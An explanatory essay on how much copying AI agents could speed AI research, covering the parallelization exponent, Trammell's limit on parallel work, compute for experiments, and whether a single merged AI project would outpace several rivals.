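Park's results are harder to fit into his account. Independent agents never solved LP85 and never got the digit recognizer below 3,160 bytes, so communication enabled teams to do what separate attempts with the same model did not. Park's results still don't rule out quickly diminishing returns. A single agent solved about 0.5 percent of the games, and a team of three solved 4.6 percent. If the gain grew logarithmically with team size, a team of five would solve about 6.5 percent, or 32 of its 500 trials. The teams of five solved 40, and chance could explain the difference.

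Speed and ability are also hard to separate when a problem takes a long chain of discoveries. In the ten-step example, a lone agent would finish eventually, but it would almost certainly miss a four-day deadline that the team would almost certainly meet. An agent working alone would need 100 years to put in the 880,000 hours that the Navier–Stokes group could have used. Nobody knows whether it would have found the proof, but even if it had, the result would have come too late for a project that needed it this year.

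What counts as a gain also depends on the job. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents working through networks of dependent steps and scores them separately on the share of steps they finish and the best result from any step. More coverage helps a search for security flaws, but a search for one proof benefits only if the best result improves. Naam's claim is about the best result.

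Naam has a stronger case when he doubts that more copies will produce repeated conceptual breakthroughs. The Navier–Stokes agents started from a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out. The Euler proof is a better counterexample if Bubeck is right that it took a different route from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but it needed nearly 100 agents, not thousands. Naam's evidence about office work is less direct. He notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, but longer reasoning and larger jobs can increase token use, as can more agents.

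Other writers expect more from teams. A week after Naam's post, the mathematician Giansiracusa (2026) argued in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can do together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that because it is hard to predict which steps a complex problem will require, several instances trying different strategies can solve problems that one would not. It cites a system of Claude agents that did 90.2 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal research test. That comparison doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with as many tokens as the team. But if developers start training models to cooperate, later teams may do better than the curves Naam measured suggest.

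Naam leaves room for this, since his forecast holds only without breakthroughs in how well agents can divide problems. Trammell treats this ability as a separate input to research, which he calls parallelization technology. For example, a factory must test changes to its production line one at a time unless it has an accurate simulator that can test them all at once. Extra researchers are useful only up to the number that the available tools can keep busy. By this reasoning, the scoreboard in Park's packing task and the proof checker in mathematics may have helped the teams as much as the agents' ability to talk to each other.

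Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's post on his blog, wondered how much the argument matters while models keep improving so quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8 percent of the games, but according to Park and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra now succeeds on the benchmark easily.

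## How much faster research goes with more copies

Economists who study technological progress usually express the benefit of extra researchers as one number, the parallelization exponent λ (the Greek letter lambda). Their rule is

research speed = constant × (research effort)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes research 1.62 times as fast, and if λ is 0.4, only 1.32 times. Over the much larger increases that copying might bring, the choice of λ matters far more:

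| Research effort | Speed at λ = 0.4 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Speed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.5 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 16 times | 126 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 250 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

### Where estimates of λ come from

The rule belongs to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the model to AI, where the technology is the efficiency of training methods. Written out, it is

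improvement per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. If β is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances, because the easier ideas have already been found.

Some economists have estimated λ by looking at how the number of patents rises with research spending. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that such estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, though, and the history of growth can't settle the matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows why. When effort and technology both grow steadily, the model implies

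β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R

so the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β. In his baseline, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.93 fits those numbers, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.37. Both versions describe the same past. But if effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, research would at first go 1,000 times as fast in one version and 16 times as fast in the other.

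### What a λ measured on people contains

Economists often explain a λ below 1 by duplicated work, which they call "stepping on toes". For example, two laboratories may solve the same problem because neither knows what the other is doing. Copies that keep a shared log can avoid repeating work recorded there. In Park's experiments, each team also had to claim an approach nobody else was using. But copies tend to think of the same approaches, so without such rules they would probably duplicate more work than people do.

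A λ measured on people also reflects how much coordination slows them down. Copying reduces the work of training newcomers and removes some conflicts of interest. But a thousand agents can't follow each other's work, and they still misunderstand each other.

Copying completely removes only one loss, the decline in average talent as an organization grows. A laboratory that grows from 100 researchers to 10,000 has to hire people it would earlier have turned down, whereas the ten-thousandth copy is as good as the first. Suppose average quality falls in proportion to N^(−0.2) as the number of researchers, N, rises. Quality-adjusted effort then grows as N^0.8, so a measured λ of 0.4 corresponds to an exponent of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for researchers of constant quality. A thousand copies would then do research about 32 times as fast as one copy, rather than 16 times. The correction is smaller if economists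 measured effort by spending, because better researchers earn more, so spending already reflects part of the decline in quality.

So we can't assume that a human λ applies to copies. The right value could be higher for work that managers can divide and check, and lower for work that depends on new ideas.

Copies can also think faster than people, which λ doesn't count. A forecasting post titled *Appendix* sets λ at 0.7 and estimates the gain from a better model as

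(reduction in cost)^0.7 × (increase in speed)^0.3 × (gain in productivity per token)

A model that needs a tenth as much compute to run allows ten times as many copies, which speeds up research by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. The exponent for speed is low because the formula holds the total number of tokens fixed. If copies write ten times as fast, the same processors can run only a tenth as many, so research speeds up by a factor of 10 × 0.1^0.7, or about 2. For the same number of tokens, a few fast copies therefore do better than many slow ones.

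### Duplicating one talented researcher

Suppose a leading laboratory could make any number of copies of Ava, its best engineer. People who expect very fast progress from automated research argue that total research effort would rise in proportion to the number of Avas. The copies would start with the same training and ideas, but they could learn new fields and think of new things. Copying would also hold talent constant, whereas hiring draws on a limited pool, so the laboratory would have to accept weaker candidates as it hired more people. The copies would work on different tasks, so the argument does not require a second Ava to improve the answer to a question the first has already answered.

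Critics accept this for a few copies but not for thousands. If a company's staff were all copies of Ava, they would share the same blind spots, like the hundred Einsteins in Trammell's example. Critics also doubt that the number of finished tasks is the right measure. Asking five instances of a chatbot for research ideas doesn't make the final idea five times as good.

Part of this dispute is about whether the quantity that grows is effort or progress. Effort could rise in proportion to the number of Avas while progress rose more slowly, because λ applies after the effort has been counted. The objection about blind spots is more serious because it concerns the effort itself, though it matters less where results can be tested.

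Tadepalli also disputes the assumption that research depends only on total effort. If it did, enough weak researchers could replace a strong one, and some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it would be just as implausible for copies of a weak model.

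His own model divides research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited copies, research effort can't exceed

human effort × (1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 (no making up) | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 (his baseline) |
|---|---|---|
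| 50% | 2 times human effort | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |

These ceilings apply to effort, so λ makes the resulting gain in research speed even smaller. At λ = 0.4, even the 370-fold increase in effort would make research only about 11 times as fast. A model that can do more of the tasks raises the ceiling, unlike more copies of the same model.

### Trammell's limit on parallel work

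With a constant λ, enough research effort can produce any speed of progress. At λ = 0.7, about 5.5 million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of the factory in his example in ten minutes.

His July 2026 model therefore adds a limit:

usable effort = the smaller of raw research effort and the effort that parallelization technology can put to use

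A project whose tools for dividing and combining work can keep 10,000 copies busy would gain nothing from another 10,000 until those tools improved. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the limit rises:

| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The limit doesn't matter, and standard growth models hold |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
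| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks that in the past this technology usually improved fast enough that the number of researchers limited progress more than the technology did. Automation could change that by increasing the number of researchers much more quickly.

He agrees that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. He expects this to greatly raise the limit on how many researchers a project can use, but only once, and writes that "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling". Suppose the limit rises from 10,000 to a million. A project that starts with 10,000 copies and doubles them every six months would reach the new limit in a little over three years.

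According to Trammell, the models that economists and AI forecasters use have no such limit. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Trammell's limit, however, would remain even if AI could do every task.

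Nobody has measured how high the limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work or add coordination work, and whether better tools change that size. Keeping the time the same matters because a group that runs longer also uses up the easy improvements, and its slowdown would look like a limit on parallel work. The team experiments described earlier come close to this design, but Park's teams had at most five agents.

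### Experiments that have to run in order

Even perfectly coordinated copies would have to wait for experiments. A training run is a long series of small updates to a model's weights, each starting from the result of the last. More processors allow more runs at once and can speed up each update to some extent. Trammell writes that beyond that, only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten a run.

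A project can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once, either. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The wait also affects how fast AI can improve AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that technology can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If every round needs at least one month-long training run, there can be no more than 12 a year. More copies could make each round's improvement larger, and progress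 could still be extremely fast, but technology could not become infinite in a finite time.

### Compute for experiments

Copies and experiments both need processors, and a processor running a copy can't run an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

How much extra copies speed up research depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. A careful researcher may learn as much from one well-designed test as a careless one learns from ten, but at some point somebody has to train a model and see what happens. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an attempt to measure this from the relative prices of labor and compute, which they describe as inconclusive. Compute seems easy to replace with labor if it means total processing power, but almost impossible to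 replace if it means the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models.

Better judgment about which experiments to run is one way to get more from the same processors. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent, counting only how much more research work AI does with the compute that runs it. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, argues that the gain from choosing better experiments should be added to that figure. This gain comes from better models rather than more copies, because a thousand copies with poor judgment would choose the same poor experiments.

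### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports what five current or former researchers at leading AI companies expected from copying. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra processors to run the copies.

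The researchers guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Since 900^0.1 is about 2 and 900^0.44 is about 20, their guesses correspond to a λ between 0.1 and 0.44. This isn't a measurement of λ for copies, because the 900 combines the copies' speed with how many there are.

Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. If it were the only limit, a twofold speedup would mean that experiments take up about half of a project's time today, and a twentyfold speedup would mean they take up about 5 percent. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for processors, so more thinking would not help enormously.

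They disagreed mostly about how much better the experiments could become. One thought that avoiding subtle mistakes, such as testing a misguided question, would save a great deal. Another replied that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can do. Copies could easily run many more small experiments, since these are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. For example, training on human ratings helped GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-2.

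One interviewee expected large gains from better organization and mentioned that copies with the same weights might coordinate in ways people can't. The interviewee also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies run even when they are badly organized. If that's right, removing the coordination losses Brooks described would add many ordinary experiments but few exceptional ones.

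Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents did much research work.

### OpenAI's tokens and experiments

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own figures about its staff. Naam uses them to compare a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher with a 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025.

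λ would be only about 0.1 if tokens measured effort and experiments measured progress, because 124^0.1 is about 1.6. Neither assumption holds, since agents use many tokens on work other than experiments, such as fixing infrastructure and monitoring runs, and one good experiment can produce more progress than ten poor ones. The 1.6-fold rise may also overstate the effect of agents, because OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the same period.

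The report contains a better clue that compute is scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the processors allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed processors. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for them. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

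People were also still a bottleneck. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company had many agents working under people, so its figures are weak evidence about a project in which copies do everything.

### The slow-corporations argument

The 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that people underestimate what extra labor could do. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to running one Nvidia H100 processor for 10 million years.

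| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's 100 best |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If losing that much labor slows research tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. The essay's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

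Extra workers may help less as their number grows. To allow for this, the argument uses a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Cutting the number of researchers from 4,000 to 800 would then slow research by a factor of about 3 (5^0.7 = 3.1), and raising it from 4,000 to 200,000 would speed research up by about the same factor (50^0.3 = 3.2).

A skeptic could reply that companies already hire until an extra dollar spent on staff helps as much as one spent on compute. Removing most of the labor would then slow research more than adding labor would speed it up, just as losing its water would hurt a wheat field more than extra water would help it. The essay answers that AI research compute has grown more than a millionfold since 2012 and labor has remained useful throughout, so today's mix of labor and compute is unlikely to be a special turning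 point. Researchers 50 times slower than us could make the same objection, and they would be wrong.

A commenter thought this misstated the skeptics' view. In the commenter's account, skeptics think research is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, which did not grow with compute because the leading models grew too. The essay's author suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, about a thousandth of the size it could otherwise train, and run many experiments near that scale. This would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress, which much faster research might recover. The commenter found the strategy plausible but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models.

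The essay also assumes that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of copies having similar ideas. Raising the workforce from 4,000 to 200,000 makes research only about 3.2 times as fast under the essay's exponents, so most of the predicted twentyfold speedup must come from faster and better researchers.

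## One giant project or several

The value of λ also determines how much a project gains by absorbing its rivals. Suppose four projects each hold a quarter of the available compute, run equally good models and keep their results secret. If they merge, the new project has four times the research effort of each original project and works 4^λ times as fast.

The gain from merging is smaller if one project was already ahead or if results leak. A leader with 40 percent of the compute gains only a factor of 2.5^λ by absorbing the rest. If each of four equal projects learns half of what the other three find, it already benefits from 2.5 shares of effort. Merging raises this to four shares, a gain of a factor of 1.6^λ.

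| λ | Four equal projects | Leader already has 40% of the compute | Four equal projects, half of results leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4.0 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

If copying raised λ from 0.3 to 0.8, merging four equal projects would make research 3.0 times as fast instead of 1.5. These figures assume that compute is the only limit, so a project that spends much of its time waiting for experiments would gain less.

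The merged project's lead would not keep growing at this rate, because the easiest ideas run out. We can estimate the lead with Tadepalli's growth model, in which the level of technology depends on all the research done so far, and his baseline assumption that research effort keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. After a year, the merged project's software would be about 3 times as efficient as an unmerged project's if λ is 1, and about 1.7 times if λ is 0.4. In both cases the ratio would level off at a little over four, equal to about a year and a half of progress at the past rate.

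This estimate leaves out the effect of better AI on research. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in ability if AI is speeding up AI research enormously.

But rivals can speed each other up too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder later research becomes. If the ratio is above 1, improvements amplify themselves from one generation of AI to the next. As an invented example, suppose each of four projects has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.15 from each rival's. None would amplify its improvements alone, but the group's ratio is 0.7 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.15. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration without a merger if enough knowledge passes between companies. In Burtsev's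 basic model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing this ratio.

### One project can divide itself

The strongest argument for a single project is that it can imitate several. A project with 200,000 copies can split them into four teams of 50,000 and forbid the teams to communicate. It then does what four rivals would have done, so it should do no worse. Unlike rivals, it can also pass a discovery to every team or move compute from a failing approach to a promising one.

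Economists made a similar case for parallel teams long before AI. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) sets out a mathematical model for the US Air Force's research policy. It builds on an earlier finding that running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages may be the most efficient way to do research. The case is clearest when the technical advance sought is large.

Suppose exploring an approach takes 5 units of compute and completing it takes another 95. Four secretive rivals that each explore and complete a different approach use 400 units in total. A single project could explore all four, pick the best and complete it with 115. The saving depends on picking well after exploring, and a project that picks badly abandons the approach that would have worked.

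Dwarkesh expects copying to make this kind of organization easier. An owner could copy a whole team that has worked well together and assign the copies to different projects. A firm could also allocate compute to its departments based on their performance, which would reproduce within one company some of the competition that exists between companies.

The argument holds only if the teams differ as much as rivals would and the project's leaders let the teams pursue approaches that the leaders think are wrong.

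### A second chance for rejected ideas

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, published in its final form in 1986, analyzed what happens when decision-makers sometimes reject good ideas and accept bad ones. They compared two firms that decide independently with two levels of a bureaucracy. If one firm rejects an idea, the other may still accept it. In the bureaucracy, an idea goes ahead only if both levels approve it. If each decision-maker accepts an idea with probability p, its chances are

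two independent firms = 1 − (1 − p)²

two levels of a bureaucracy = p²

Suppose each decision-maker accepts half of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones.

| | Good idea goes ahead | Bad idea goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent judges, either can approve | 75% | 19% |
| Two identical judges | 50% | 10% |
| Two independent judges, both must approve | 25% | 1% |

Two identical judges always agree, so the second adds nothing. Independent firms back more good ideas than a single project does, but also more bad ones, so which arrangement is better depends on the ideas the judges would disagree about. If ten out of 100 ideas are good, about 5 good ones and 16 bad ones would get one vote for and one against. Going ahead with all of them is worthwhile if a good idea gains more than about 3.2 times what a bad one loses.

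That is probably true of small experiments, which cost little and occasionally lead to a method that a company uses for years. It is less likely to be true of a full-scale training run. A single project could apply the same distinction by letting any team start a cheap test but requiring wide agreement for an expensive one.

Sah and Stiglitz then let the decision-makers choose how strict to be. Independent firms become stricter because each knows that the other has already rejected some of the ideas it sees. In a worked case where a good idea gains as much as a bad one loses, independent firms earn more than the bureaucracy if fewer than half of the ideas are good. Most research ideas fail, so this result favors having several decision-makers. But the firms pay to evaluate some ideas twice, and neither considers how its choices affect the other.

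None of this requires the decision-makers to belong to different companies. One project could adopt the rule that any team may go ahead with an idea. What it can't create by adopting a rule is independence between the judges. If their decisions have a correlation of r, the chance that at least one backs the idea is

1 − (1 − p)² − r × p × (1 − p)

If two projects each have a 50 percent chance of accepting a good idea, the chance that at least one accepts it falls from 75 percent when their decisions are independent to 50 percent when they are perfectly correlated. It is 52 percent at the correlation of 0.91 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found among copies of one small model, and 61 percent at the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models from three companies. These correlations come from estimating quantities and comparing responses, so they are only a rough guide to research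 decisions. They suggest that using rival models instead of copies would add 9 percentage points to the idea's chance, while full independence would add 23.

Rival projects also have different leaders. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralized system. An excellent leader does a great deal of good in such a system, so its results depend heavily on who leads it. If the leaders of each of four projects had an independent 30 percent chance of backing the wrong approach, all four would do so less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single project. Leaders who read the same benchmark results would not err independently, so the true difference is smaller.

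### How different rival projects are

Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Burtsev says companies resemble each other because they watch their competitors, hire from the same pool of people, reuse the same software and sometimes use the same models.

This similarity weakens the case for several projects, because companies that think alike are more likely to reject the same ideas. It probably also leads them to duplicate more of each other's work. But the channels that make the companies alike also spread their results, so merging them would save less duplicated work than merging projects that kept everything secret.

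A merger of four existing companies would begin with four sets of weights, and keeping them all might take little extra compute. If each company spent 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024 by the earlier estimate, the merged project could keep training four models of the same size for 10 percent of its compute, or train one for 2.5 percent. Keeping four models would therefore use an extra 7.5 percent of its research compute, and the project would give up the easier coordination that identical weights allow.

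Leaving the teams alone would be harder. If one of the four models fell behind for six months, the project's leaders would have good reasons to drop it and give its compute to the best one. A separate company with its own investors could keep going, which would sometimes waste compute, though the company would sometimes turn out to be right. A single project can imitate separate companies only if its leaders commit in advance to funding work they no longer believe in, and they could break that commitment later.

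### Compute beyond the cap

Trammell's limit on how many copies a project can keep usefully busy would reduce the gain from pooling, even if λ is high. If each of the four projects runs 50,000 copies, a merged one would run 200,000.

| Most copies a project can use | Gain from merging at λ = 0.3 | Gain at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 or more | 1.5 times | 3.0 times |
| 100,000 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
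| 50,000 or fewer | none | none |

The limit would have the same effect on a leader that simply owned more processors. Suppose it had four times as many copies as its closest rival, and both doubled their copies every six months. The rival would reach any fixed limit a year after the leader, and from then on the two would have the same usable research effort. The leader would keep whatever it had discovered in the meantime, but its extra copies would no longer increase its lead.

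A leader could raise its own limit with better tools for dividing and combining work. Trammell points out that developing such tools is a research problem subject to the same limit. If the leader kept the tools secret, the limit might preserve its lead instead of eroding it. If the tools became public, as software for coordinating agents often has, everyone's limit would rise.

A leader could still use the surplus compute to train larger models, run more experiments or let each copy think for longer. Trammell treats smarter copies as a separate source of faster progress. But in Burtsev's model, extra research effort can't make improvements compound faster than the development cycle allows. If each cycle takes six months and multiplies an improvement by 1.5, the improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much compute the project has.

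### The prediction of larger firms

Economists have begun to ask the same question about companies in general. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection by recording knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and processing far more of it in one place. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

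Their example is a chain of cafés. A manager who owns a café has a reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes, because that knowledge keeps its value even if the manager falls out with headquarters. On the other hand, headquarters can make decisions in the different cafés fit together. Let m be the factor by which this coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let a be the share of that value the manager could get without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is better if

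m > 1 + 3a

If a manager could get 40 percent of the value alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.2. This holds only if the managers' knowledge can be transferred. If it exists only in their heads, manager ownership is always better in the model. AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can handle only K of N cafés, the condition for central ownership becomes

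m > (N / K) × (1 + a × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and a = 0.4, m must exceed about 7 if headquarters can handle 20 of them, but only about 1.4 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, K, partly because context windows have grown so long. These conditions are sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary.

Copies fit this model even better than people do. The model's main reason for local ownership is to motivate managers, and a copy probably doesn't need to own a laboratory to work hard in it. But context rot and the losses between layers of a hierarchy suggest that K for research is still well below what the length of a context window implies.

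Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that centralization has already begun. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today, and firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger. Walmart's headquarters, for example, uses live sales data to decide what each store stocks. These trends began long before today's AI, and selling groceries is much more predictable than research. They note that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation or uncertainty, which describes AI research well. They also predict bigger firms, but there could still be several of them.

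### Proposals for a single national or global project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the country race for advanced AI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports both and criticizes the comparison with nuclear weapons. So far the government has instead spread its money across many projects. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI, has committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each.

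One argument for pooling is that almost no one could afford the largest training runs alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies that would share the cost of very large computing clusters. This argument doesn't depend on how well copies coordinate, because it concerns the cost of a single training run. Countries could share a cluster and still run separate research projects on it.

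Other writers use "coordination" to mean an agreement between rivals to go more slowly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes companies that say they would like to spend more on safety but fear that competitors would overtake them. A single global project could choose its own balance between progress and safety research. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar case but warns that such a project could entrench its power permanently and would remove the safeguards that competition provides. Both papers describe the international cooperation it would require as extremely hard to achieve. Their case for merging rests on the owners' incentives, so it would hold even if a thousand copies coordinated no better than a thousand people.

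Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this question in the most detail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) It weighs the speed gained by combining Western compute against the bureaucracy and reduced innovation a single project would probably bring, and doesn't settle which effect is larger.

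In the pooling calculation, merging four equal projects with a λ of 0.3 would bring no gain in speed if bureaucracy slowed the merged project by a third. With a λ of 0.8, bureaucracy would have to slow it by two thirds to cancel the gain. Copying could reduce bureaucracy by replacing layers of human managers, but a national project would also answer to government officials, and copies wouldn't remove the delays that oversight causes. Copying strengthens the objection that merging reduces innovation, since a project built on one set of weights would have less variety than the companies it replaced.

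Forethought also notes that China might respond by centralizing its own AI development. If both countries each merged four equal projects and had the same λ, both would speed up by the same factor, so neither would gain a relative advantage from pooling. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

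In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam also considers concentrated power the greatest risk, and argues for having many AI developers. He denies that advanced AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. This fits his view that adding agents brings rapidly diminishing gains, which means a low λ. A high λ combined with secrecy is one thing that could make a single large developer much more productive than several small ones.

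Cotra considers trying to keep several companies level, but notes that a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe and that this balance would be hard to engineer. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals could then run copies of the leader's best model on their own processors or rent them, so the leader would need more compute, better tools or unpublished results to stay ahead.
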